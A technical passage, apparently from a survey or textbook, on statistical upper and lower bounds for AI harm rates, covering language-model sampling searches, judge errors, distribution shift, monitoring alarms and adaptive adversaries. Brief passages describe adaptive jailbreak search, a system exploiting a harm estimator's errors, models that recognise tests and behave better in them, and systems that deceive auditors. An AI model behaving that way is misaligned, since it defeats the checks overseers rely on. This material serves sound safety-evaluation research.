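Sometimes an engineer knows the structure of a model but has little data on its parameters. Suppose a simulated run ends in harm exactly when one component fails, and the real component has passed all 100 of its tests. If the engineer sets the failure probability to the observed rate, zero, no simulated run will end in harm. A million runs would then give a 95% upper bound of three in a million on the probability of harm, even though the 100 real tests support a bound of only about three in a hundred.

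Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, avoid this mistake by drawing new parameter values from their posterior before every run. With a uniform prior, the share of harmful runs in the component example then approaches the posterior mean of 1/102, or about 0.01. More simulation makes this estimate of the mean more precise but adds no information about the component.

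The method was tested on a simulated agent that follows a ten-step plan on a grid with obstacles. Each move fails with an unknown probability, and the agent has observed only ten moves. The plan is acceptable if the agent has at least a 90% chance of hitting fewer than three obstacles. With a required confidence of 95%, the method kept both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections below 5%. A version that treated the observed failure rate as exact accepted too many bad plans.

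The experiment was favourable to the method because the true failure probabilities came from the same uniform distribution as the prior. Belzner and Gabor leave the effect of a wrong prior to further research. Even with the right prior, the required confidence applies to the average over parameter values rather than the true value. Suppose a plan always succeeds under parameter values with 80% of the posterior weight, and succeeds 60% of the time under the rest. Its average success rate is 92%, so with enough runs the method will almost certainly accept it. Yet there is a 20% chance that the plan's true success rate is only 60%, well below the required 90%.

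To limit that risk, an engineer can treat the parameter values like the world models discussed earlier and report either a credible bound on the harm rate or the highest rate within a confidence region. Belzner and Gabor mention a tool, FACT, that uses confidence intervals this way, but it examines every state of the model and so cannot handle very large models. Simulation would avoid that limit, but the engineer would then have to search the confidence region for the most dangerous parameter values and allow for sampling error at each value tested.

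## Harm bounds computed for language models

To bound a language model's harm rate, a developer can run the model itself instead of a simulation, and can often read the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). But someone still has to choose the prompts, decide what counts as one trial and judge which answers are harmful, and published bounds differ widely in all three choices.

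### Many answers to one prompt

Language models usually sample each token at random, so a prompt that almost always produces a refusal may occasionally produce a harmful answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that testers who look only at the model's most likely answer will miss this and underestimate the risk. If each answer has probability q = 1% of being harmful, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

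Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, try to bound q for a fixed prompt. One trial is an answer of up to 128 tokens. In most of their experiments, they use a list of keywords to judge whether an answer is harmful. When the prompt asks for the ingredients of an explosive, for example, any answer that names one of three acids counts as harmful.

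Their baseline is a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from sampled answers. Its lower end is zero if no sampled answer is harmful, so they propose a search that can find harmful answers too rare to appear in a sample.

The search treats all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Suppose a model begins with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and half of the answers that begin with "Sure" are harmful. A sample of 100 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. A search that follows the "Sure" branch can find harmful answers with a total probability of up to 0.0005. The total it finds is a lower bound on q and needs no failure level δ, because any harmful answers it missed could only raise the total.

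Nazeri and colleagues decide which branches to follow by comparing the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. The search favours probable branches whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less harm, but the lower bound is still valid.

The table shows some of the results for models that choose among their 20 most likely next tokens. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Each method could generate only about 1,000 tokens in total.

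| Model and request | Temperature | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive for "peaceful purposes" | 0.2 | 0 to 0.264 | 0 |
| Phi-4, same request | 1.0 | 0 to 0.284 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive for a bomb | 0.2 | 0 to 0.038 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, same request | 1.0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosive for a bomb | 0.2 | 0 to 0.086 | 3 × 10⁻³³ |
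| Llama 3.1 8B, same request | 1.0 | 0 to 0.068 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 1.0 | 0.027 to 0.235 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A positive lower bound proves that the model can give a harmful answer, but even a lower bound of zero doesn't prove that the model is safe. The bound for Phi-4 is zero because the search found no harmful answers, but the sample is consistent with a harm rate of up to 26%. A very small lower bound also doesn't show that harmful answers are rare. In the last row, a tenth of the sampled answers were harmful, yet the harmful answers found by the search had a total probability of less than one in a trillion.

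The upper ends of the intervals are high because the samples were tiny. The upper bound of 0.264 comes from 12 answers, all harmless. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 3,000 harmless answers, or at most 384,000 tokens, which is feasible for one prompt but not for every prompt users might write.

### Bounding the probability from both sides

A search of the tree can also give an upper bound if it tracks what it has not yet explored. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) divides the total probability into answers found harmful, answers found acceptable and unfinished answers. The probability of harm is at least the harmful share and at most the harmful and unfinished shares combined, and neither bound depends on sampling.

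Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer. They prove that no other order resolves all answers above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the model. The method still works only for short answers, because the number of branches grows quickly with length. They limited answers to 16 tokens in a test of privacy leaks and to 32 tokens in tests of insecure code and toxic language.

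Even then, much of the probability was unresolved. On 300 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, the average probability of a toxic answer was between 0.09 and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, and between 0.76 and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "safe" if the probability of a violation is at most 10%, which is a hundred times the risk level in the running example. By this standard, 142 of the 300 prompts were safe for Qwen3-4B, 54 were risky and 104 were undecided.

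### Distributions of prompts and conversations

Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger collection to extend these results beyond individual prompts. Each prompt combined a basic request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. Each prompt now counts as one trial, and the outcome is whether the search showed it to be risky. A privacy prompt is risky if the model reveals a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models tested. For toxicity, the lower bounds range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to about 90% for the worst model.

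Computing an upper bound requires counting undecided prompts as risky. For Qwen3-4B, 158 toxicity prompts were risky or undecided, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 58%.

If the developer only wants the average harm rate over the collection, ordinary sampling is more efficient. The toxicity search for Llama-3.3-70B used about 153,000 runs of the model, enough to generate about 4,800 complete answers to fresh prompts. Those answers would estimate the average harm rate to within about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whereas the bounds from the search are 21 points apart. The search is more useful for identifying which prompts are risky.

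A trial can also be a whole conversation. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) studies 68 scenarios in which a user seeks help with chemical or biological weapons or cybercrime. For each scenario, the researchers collect 100 related questions, link those with similar meanings, and generate conversations by moving randomly between questions. One version of the method moves to questions closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and further from it after the model refuses. GPT-4o judges whether any answer in the conversation reveals the harmful information.

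Each 95% interval is based on 50 conversations sampled for one scenario and one way of generating conversations. The median interval for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime was 0.72 to 0.94 when the conversations included occasional jailbreak prompts, texts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. For Amazon's Nova Premier, it was 0 to 0.071. This design cannot give a lower upper bound than 0.071, however safe the model is, because that is the result when all 50 conversations are harmless. A developer who only needs the average over the 40 cybercrime scenarios could pool their 2,000 conversations, which would give an upper bound of 0.0015 if none were harmful.

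Testing a model with single questions can greatly understate the risk of a conversation. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound on conversation risk exceeded the rate for questions asked separately by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases. Wang and colleagues caution that the bound and the rate are not directly comparable.

Another approach is to compute a bound for each turn of a conversation and combine the bounds, but the combined guarantee weakens with every turn, as repeated one-step guarantees do. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this weakening by grouping similar conversation states and modelling how the safety margin changes from turn to turn.

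Developers can also bound the risk of a model together with its safeguards. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal methods to compute an upper bound on the risk of guarded generation that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It can certify several guardrail settings at once, with a correction for multiple testing.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test with a few thousand prompts gives little information about the riskiest prompt among a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability of a harmful output, even if the model never produced one during the test. They usually calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword.

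Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−s),

and estimate c and s from the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of harm above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent has then fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, for a tenfold increase in n. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 0.2%, one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7% and one in a million will exceed 6.5%.

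The method was tested on prompts that another model wrote to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of harm among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, so it would have held as an upper bound in only about two thirds of cases.

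Researchers have also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Jones and colleagues provide no uncertainty estimates, and they assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Their method can warn a developer of a problem that ordinary testing would miss, but it does not support a claim with a stated ε and δ.

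### Error bars on small evaluations

Many language-model evaluations contain fewer than a few hundred questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should not use the textbook interval for tests this small. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true success rates were spread uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

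Two alternatives, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval, came close to their nominal coverage even in small tests. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a normal approximation would not reject when the variance is calculated from that rate rather than from the observed rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals unnecessarily wide.

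The Bayesian interval has an advantage in the main simulation because the true rates are drawn from the same uniform distribution as its prior. The simulation also provides little evidence about rare harms, since only about one simulated model in a thousand had a rate below 0.001.

For 3,000 trials without harm, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.00090, slightly below the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.00100. A system with a harm rate just above 0.00090 would complete 3,000 trials without harm 6.7% of the time, more than the permitted 5%. The difference is small, but a developer who has promised 95% coverage at every harm rate should use Clopper–Pearson.

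Questions that share a source, such as several about the same passage, create a larger problem. In small simulated tests with such questions, even a textbook interval adjusted for the grouping had poor coverage. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) likewise advises evaluators to plan around the number of sources. The same concern applies to the 300 toxicity prompts in the *BEAVER* experiments, which combine only 50 basic requests with instructions. These prompts support a claim about new combinations of those requests and instructions, but are much weaker evidence about new requests.

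### What an imperfect judge does to the bound

All these figures describe what a judge labels as harmful.

| Study | One trial | Source of trials | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | One answer | A fixed prompt | Mostly keyword lists |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | One prompt, with the probabilities of its possible answers | Basic requests combined with adversarial instructions | A list of email addresses, rules for insecure code, or a toxicity classifier |
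| Wang and colleagues | One conversation | Random sequences of related questions | GPT-4o |
| Jones and colleagues | One prompt, with the probability of a harmful output | Mostly prompts written by a model to elicit dangerous instructions | Usually a specified sentence or keyword |

None of these bounds or forecasts accounts for the judge's mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the judge. A keyword list would wrongly flag a warning that names one of the three acids and miss a useful recipe that avoids those names.

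Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is p, the judge flags answers at a rate of

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a developer collects 3,000 answers and the judge flags none. The rate r at which the judge flags answers is then below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Since r is at least s × p, where s is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and p is the harm rate, p is at most 0.001/s. This bound is 0.00125 if the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, 0.002 if it catches half and 0.01 if it catches a tenth. If the judge cannot recognise the kind of harm the model causes, the absence of flags gives no bound on p.

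False alarms make the bound too high. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly harmless model will receive about 30 flags in 3,000 trials, and the Clopper–Pearson bound will be about 0.014. The developer could subtract the 1%, but would then need about 27,000 trials to support a bound of 0.001, even if the false-alarm rate f were known exactly. Having experts review the 30 flagged answers is much cheaper. The review removes the false alarms but doesn't find harmful answers that the judge missed.

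To estimate how often the judge misses harmful answers, the developer can test it on answers experts have already identified as harmful. Suppose it catches 50 out of 50. Using half of δ for this test and half for the 3,000 clean trials, the developer can conclude that s is at least 0.929 and r is at most 0.00123. The harm rate is then at most 0.00123/0.929, or 0.0013, with 95% confidence overall. This calculation assumes that the 50 examples resemble the harmful answers the model would give, which is difficult to check when the model has not yet given any.

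A judge's overall accuracy is less helpful, because if one answer in a thousand is harmful, a judge that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Overall accuracy can still give a conservative bound. Every harmful answer is either flagged or misjudged, so p is at most r plus the judge's error rate. A judge with a certified error rate of 1% would raise the developer's bound from 0.001 to 0.011.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes such certificates by comparing judges with human or expert labels. Each certificate applies only to the benchmark's prompts and, if the judge assesses answers, to the model that produced them. A developer who uses the same judge on a new model would need new labels, because that model's harmful answers might be harder to recognise.

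Even a perfect judge of answers would not measure harm to people. Srivastava points out that safeguards can stop a failure before it hurts anyone, and that harm can occur without a technical failure, for instance through misuse. A developer who claims that a safeguard lowers the rate of harm needs separate evidence of how often the safeguard works when the model has failed.

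## When deployment differs from the test conditions

A bound computed from the 3,000 clean trials applies to the conditions under which testers ran them. In deployment, users may write in other languages, raise new topics or give the system longer tasks. The developer needs a further assumption to infer anything from the bound about these new conditions.

### Two corrections for a limited shift

Let test(x) and use(x) be the probabilities of case x in the tests and in deployment, and let harm(x) be the probability that the system causes harm in that case. The harm rate in deployment exceeds the harm rate in the tests by

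Σ ( use(x) − test(x) ) × harm(x).

At worst, harm(x) is 1 in every case that is more common in deployment than in testing, and 0 in all others. The sum then includes only the positive differences, and it equals the *total variation distance* between the test and deployment distributions. If this distance is at most 0.05, the harm rate can rise by at most 0.05, so a bound of 0.001 in testing becomes 0.051 in deployment.

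The developer might instead be able to limit ratios. If no case is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the tests, then

Σ use(x) × harm(x) ≤ 10 × Σ test(x) × harm(x),

and a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.01.

A total variation limit of 0.05 allows one deployment case in 20 to be of a kind that never occurred in the tests. All of these cases may end in harm, so no amount of testing can bring the bound below 0.05. A limit on the ratio excludes new kinds of cases, because their ratio would be infinite. It does allow a rare kind to become ten times as common, but more testing can lower the corrected bound, and about 30,000 clean trials would bring it back to 0.001.

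Both corrections apply to any bound on a probability under the test distribution. The table applies them to examples from earlier sections.

| Guarantee under test conditions | Bound | Total variation at most 0.05 | Ratio at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound, 3,000 clean trials | 0.0010 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Credible bound with Jeffreys' prior, same trials | 0.00064 | 0.051 | 0.0064 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, 10,000 clean trials, divergence 50 | 0.0058 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
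| Scenario bound, ten variables, 4,764 scenarios | 0.0069 | 0.057 | 0.069 |
| Conformal prediction, chance of missing the next outcome | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The failure level δ stays the same only if the limit on the shift is certain. The corrections also assume that harm(x) is the same in the tests and in use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them breaks this assumption. Counting "this is a test" as part of the case would restore it, but the two distributions would then have no cases in common. Their total variation distance would be 1 and the ratio would be infinite, so neither correction would give a useful bound.

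### Why test data cannot supply the limit

Suppose two developers test the same system on cases drawn from the same distribution. One will deploy it to users like those in the tests, and the other to users who make a new and dangerous kind of request 5% of the time. Both developers see the same kind of test results, so neither can calculate from those results which limit on the probability of harm applies to its deployment.

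A sample of deployment prompts is mostly useful for ruling out limits on the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions. If medical questions make up 2% of the test distribution and 9% of the deployment distribution, the distance is at least 0.07, so a limit of 0.05 is wrong. Finding no such difference does not confirm the limit. For example, if the two distributions are identical, with a trillion equally likely prompts, and the developer draws 3,000 from each, the chance that the samples share a prompt is only about one in 100,000. The absence of shared prompts is therefore almost no evidence about whether the distributions overlap.

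The ratio of a request type's share in deployment to its share in the test distribution is no easier to bound. Suppose 1% of deployment requests are of a type that appeared in none of the 3,000 tests. Its share of the test distribution was probably below 0.001, and it may have been zero. The ratio is therefore probably above ten and may be infinite.

*Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) gives bounds for shifted data that take the amount of shift as an input. The user has to choose a set of distributions large enough to contain the deployment distribution.

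### Robust scenario and PAC-Bayes bounds

*Distributionally robust* methods look for a design that meets its requirement under every distribution in a given set. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) applies this idea to chance constraints. It measures the shift by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the cases in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If every gust pushes the drone one centimetre further than before, the distance is one centimetre.

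Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, combine this distance with the scenario approach. They estimate which states a system can reach from sampled trajectories, and they surround each trajectory with all those within a radius R. Let ε be the scenario bound on the probability that a new trajectory, or any other within R of it, leaves the estimated region. If the deployment distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance μ of the sampling distribution, the probability that a trajectory leaves the region is at most

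ε + μ/R.

The drone example shows where the second term comes from. Suppose that the engineer plans a distance of one metre, plus the largest of 3,000 sampled pushes, plus a margin of R metres. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of gusts under test conditions exceed the largest sampled push. Suppose also that deployment gusts differ from their test counterparts by one centimetre on average. A gust can bring the drone too close only if its test counterpart exceeds the largest sampled push or if the two differ by more than R. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a difference that large is at most 0.01/R. A margin of half a metre therefore gives a bound of 0.001 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.021. Reducing the second term to 0.001 would take a margin of ten metres, which would keep the drone too far away for a useful inspection.

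Pantazis and Chong tested their bound on a simulated system with two state variables. They shifted the means slightly, increased the standard deviations by about 5%, and used μ = 0.0243. The share of trajectories that left the region stayed below the bound for every region shape they tried. However, if R were 0.03, the perturbation size in their first experiment, the shift term alone would be 0.81, so a bound of this kind can hold and still be too loose to use. They warn that the term can grow considerably for larger shifts unless the engineer chooses a different R.

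Majumdar and colleagues had already proposed a robust version of PAC-Bayes bounds in their work on robots. It finds the highest loss compatible with both the training sample and a limit on the divergence between the test and deployment distributions. For example, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the deployment distribution from the test distribution is at most 0.05, a harm rate of 0.001 can rise to about 0.023.

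In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) object that this earlier version applies the same penalty for shift to every policy. They use the Wasserstein distance instead. If a controller's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between disturbances, a shift of size ρ can raise its average loss by at most L × ρ. They add this term to the PAC-Bayes bound and minimise the total, which favours controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances.

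In Herceg and Antunes's example, a controller steers a simple simulated system for ten steps. After a shift in the average disturbance, the ordinary bound was too low at every sample size, while the robust bound with ρ = 0.08 held. The robust controller also performed better after the shift. They chose a shift within the radius, so the experiment does not test what happens when the shift exceeds the radius.

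A loss of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise does not fit this theorem, because it jumps at the boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The engineer could instead use a loss that is 1 within a metre of the wall and falls steadily to 0 over a further distance R. This loss is never below the yes-or-no loss, and its steepest slope is 1/R, so the penalty is ρ/R, as in the scenario bound. A suitable distance is much harder to find for language models, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

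### Change as part of the hypotheses

A Bayesian can consider theories that describe how conditions change. In Bengio and colleagues' results for dependent data, a theory can predict one harm rate during testing and another afterwards. The harm bound remains valid as conditions change, provided the true pattern of change has positive prior weight.

Suppose a developer considers two theories. Under the "stable" theory, the harm rate is always 0.0001. Under the "changing" theory, which has a prior weight of 1%, the harm rate is 0.0001 in the tests and 0.01 in deployment. Both theories predict the same test results, so the tests cannot change these weights. On the first day of deployment, the harm probability averaged over the two theories is 0.0002. The ratio rule keeps every theory whose posterior weight is at least 5% of its prior weight, so it keeps both theories and gives a bound of 0.01.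 After about 300 deployment trials without harm, the rule drops the changing theory and the bound falls to 0.0001.

Suppose the true harm rate rises to 0.01 in deployment, but the developer has considered only constant rates: the "safe", "middling" and "dangerous" theories from the earlier guardrail example. After 3,000 clean tests, the ratio rule gives a bound of 0.001, a tenth of the true rate. Harm events in deployment eventually make the dangerous theory plausible again, but this typically takes about 1,500 trials and 15 harm events. After 10,000 clean tests, it would take about 6,000 trials and 60 harm events. More clean tests delay the correction because old and new trials count equally under a constant rate.

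If the developer includes every possible change, some theories will predict certain harm from the next trial onwards, and the ratio rule will again give a bound of 1. The developer therefore has to exclude some patterns of change, which also assumes a limit on the shift, though a less visible one.

If an assumed numerical limit is wrong, the size of the mistake determines how far the true harm rate can exceed the corrected bound. If the total variation distance is 0.08 instead of the assumed 0.05, the true rate can exceed the bound by at most 0.03. If the largest ratio is 20 instead of the assumed ten, the true rate can be at most twice the bound. No such relation limits the error from a missing hypothesis. However, a posterior can adjust to harm events in deployment if at least one of its theories roughly describes the new conditions, whereas a numerical limit stays fixed. A regulator who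 has to decide before deployment can more easily dispute a single number than a long list of theories.

### From winter to summer

Some changes are familiar enough that an assessor can judge their direction. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence from one set of driving conditions to another. In its example, a self-driving car has no recorded failures in autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to know whether its failure rate in spring and summer is at most 0.001 per scenario.

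For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0001. The assessor is also 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The method computes the lowest confidence consistent with these three beliefs.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 84.4% from 200 clean summer scenarios alone, and 89.9% when 1,000 clean winter scenarios are added. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and find that further winter evidence adds less and less.

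They omit the proof, and their figures appear to be too high. The following prior agrees with all three beliefs.

| Prior weight | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 10% | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 |

Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of 82.7% without winter evidence and 84.7% with it. The lowest confidence can be no higher than these values. After 20,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence would be only 53%, because under this prior a longer clean record makes it more likely that the car never fails in winter but does fail in summer. An assessor who finds this prior absurd can exclude it by stating and defending a further belief, such as a lower limit on the winter failure rate.

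### When the deployed system changes its inputs

Deployment can itself cause a shift. If a developer introduces a filter for dangerous requests, some users will reword the requests it blocks, and the filter will then face a different distribution from the one used to design it. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies this feedback. Its method deploys a decision, samples scenarios from the resulting conditions, solves the scenario problem for a new decision, and repeats.

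In each round, the scenario bound covers the new decision only under the conditions that the previous decision produced. Zhu and Han prove that the decisions converge to one that is optimal under the conditions it creates, if changing a decision has a weak enough effect on the best response to it. For example, if moving the current decision by one unit moves the next one by at most half a unit, the distance to the final decision at least halves in each round, apart from sampling error. For convergence, the number of scenarios must also grow slowly from round to round.

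This convergence gives no harm bound for the early rounds, but one of their assumptions leads to a correction like the one for total variation. They assume that moving the deployed decision by one unit changes the probability of violating the constraint by at most some number L. The bound after redeployment is therefore

ε + L × (size of the change in the decision).

With ε = 0.01, L = 0.1 and a change of 0.2, this is 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03. The extra term disappears as the decisions stop changing, but someone still has to justify the value of L.

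Zhu and Han also simulate a filter for malicious prompts, and the filter and the prompts settle into a stable state. But in their formula, rewording a malicious prompt moves it further into the region that the filter blocks. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about users who try to get past a filter.

### Fresh labels from the new population

A developer who can label cases from deployment does not need to assume a limit on how far the population has shifted. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with an old classifier and a small labelled sample from the population that now uses it. The method trains an *audit model* on part of the sample to predict where the old classifier will be wrong, and uses the rest to set the size of the prediction sets. If new cases are exchangeable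 with the fresh sample, the sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, however much the population has changed.

One experiment used images of tissue that might contain tumours, with 90% from the hospital where the classifier was trained and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 fresh labels, ordinary conformal prediction also produced prediction sets that included the correct label 90% of the time on average, so the audit model is not needed for that guarantee. But its sets included the correct label less often on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage on those images without making the sets much larger on average.

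The improvement matters because an average of 90% would allow a method to fail on every image from the second hospital. The guarantee still concerns prediction sets rather than harm rates, and Zhou and colleagues leave continually changing populations for future work.

### How fast monitoring works, and what it costs

With the same approach, the developer regains a 95% upper bound of 0.001 on the harm rate after 2,995 clean trials from deployment. This holds whatever the shift was, as long as conditions stay the same from then on. A developer who checks after every trial needs a confidence sequence, which takes about 12,400 clean trials to reach the same bound with a uniform prior.

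These trials expose real users to the system. Supporting a risk level ε takes about 3/ε clean trials. Over that many trials, a system with a harm rate of exactly ε causes about three harm events on average, whether ε is 0.001 or one in a billion. Three such events may be acceptable if they are offensive replies, but not if they are catastrophes.

An alarm can detect a large shift sooner than a new bound can rule one out. For example, the developer could compare harm rates of 0.001 and 0.01 with a likelihood ratio that starts at 1 when deployment begins, and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. Each harm event multiplies the ratio by 10, and each clean trial multiplies it by about 0.991. By Ville's inequality, a system with a harm rate of 0.001 or less has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm. If the rate is 0.01, the alarm is triggered after about 275 trials on average, with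 about three harm events. A system with a rate of 0.003 may never trigger the alarm, even though that rate is three times the claimed limit.

Detection is much slower if the shift comes later. After 3,000 deployment trials without harm, the ratio has fallen to less than one in 500 billion, and an increase in the probability of harm to 0.01 would typically cause more than 20 harm events before the alarm. The developer can avoid this delay by starting a new test at regular intervals. With 100 planned starts, each test gets δ = 0.0005, so the threshold rises from 20 to 2,000. If the shift coincides with a new start, the alarm then comes after about 600 trials and six harm events.

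These figures count only the trials that someone reviews. Suppose a system handles a million conversations a day and experts review 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If the harm rate rises to 0.01 at the start of deployment, the first alarm design needs 275 reviewed conversations on average, which takes about seven hours. By then, users will have experienced about 2,750 harm events, of which the reviewers will have seen about three.

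A staged release, in which the developer first admits only as many users as the experts can fully review, limits the harm events before an alarm to the few that the reviewers see. The resulting bound applies only to those first users. To extend it to everyone else, the developer needs another limit on the shift or more fresh labels.

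## When an adversary chooses the inputs

Limits on distribution shift help little against an adversary who looks for the most dangerous input. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always causes harm and the others never do. The harm rate over random prompts is 0.0001, but someone who has found a dangerous prompt can cause harm every time.

### Repeated attempts and guided search

Persistence alone is often enough. A user who makes 10,000 independent attempts, each with a success probability of 0.0001, succeeds at least once with probability

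1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions eventually gave harmful answers to many queries under repeated sampling, even without jailbreak prompts.

If the attempts use different prompts, with harm probabilities q₁ to q_m, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_m).

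Jones and colleagues use this formula to forecast rare behaviour, but their misuse forecasts cover only adversaries who do not adapt to the model's answers.

An adversary who adapts to the model's responses can find a harmful prompt much faster. Suppose a prompt has four parts with ten options each, and only one of the 10,000 combinations produces harm. Trying them in random order takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If the model's refusal becomes milder whenever one more part is right, the adversary can find the right parts one at a time, in at most 40 attempts. The average harm rate over all combinations is 0.0001 in both cases.

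### Users, environments and the system itself

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) defines an adaptive adversary as one that can choose each new case based on the learner's past decisions. An outside user can do this by rewording a refused request, but usually cannot change the system or the verifier's records.

An environment can also react without anyone intending harm. If drivers learn that a self-driving car always gives way, they may cut in front of it more, and the car will then meet dangerous situations more often than it did in testing.

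The verified system can become the adversary if its training or planning favours actions that a harm estimator wrongly approves. If the estimator mistakenly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, an agent that searches through 10,000 harmful but high-reward actions will find about ten that it approves. The ratio rule for world models would withstand this search if computed exactly, because its bounds hold for all actions at once, but the agent can exploit approximation errors. If a system can recognise tests, its behaviour in them may also not represent its behaviour in use.

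### Worst-case bounds over a stated set

One remedy is to bound the harm probability for every input in a stated set, instead of averaging over inputs. Suppose that this probability is at most q for each allowed input, whatever has happened before. Each attempt is then harmless with probability at least 1 − q, so the chance of any harm in m attempts is at most

1 − (1 − q)^m.

This holds even if the adversary adapts after every answer. If q is one in a million, the probability that any of 10,000 attempts causes harm is at most 1%.

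A proof can cover a very large set of inputs, far more than the short list that testing can cover. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 fixed prompts and collects 3,000 harmless answers to each. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among the prompts bounds the probability of a harmful answer at 0.0033 for all of them at once. This takes three million answers, and a user who makes 100 attempts could still have up to a 28% chance of causing harm.

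Testing a random sample of inputs does not give a worst-case bound. If one input in a million is dangerous, 3,000 random tests will find no dangerous input 99.7% of the time.

The system must also reject every input outside the set. A bound over typed prompts, for example, does not cover instructions hidden in a web page that the system reads.

### Random audits

A verifier can also control only which cases experts review and leave the inputs to the opponent. The earlier bound for a log of past conversations, for example, depends only on the random order of the review, so it holds even if an opponent wrote every prompt.

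The verifier can also audit conversations as they finish, selecting each with probability 1%. The chance that the audit misses all of the first 299 harm events is 0.99^299, just under 5%. An adaptive adversary cannot raise this chance, because each selection is independent of everything that came before.

Audits fail if the adversary can predict which conversations will be selected, alter the log or hide harm from the experts. The experts also need to judge harm without relying on the estimator, which the system may have learned to deceive. Even a perfect audit of 1% of conversations has a 99% chance of missing any particular harm event, and it reviews conversations only after they have ended.

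### Adaptive conformal inference

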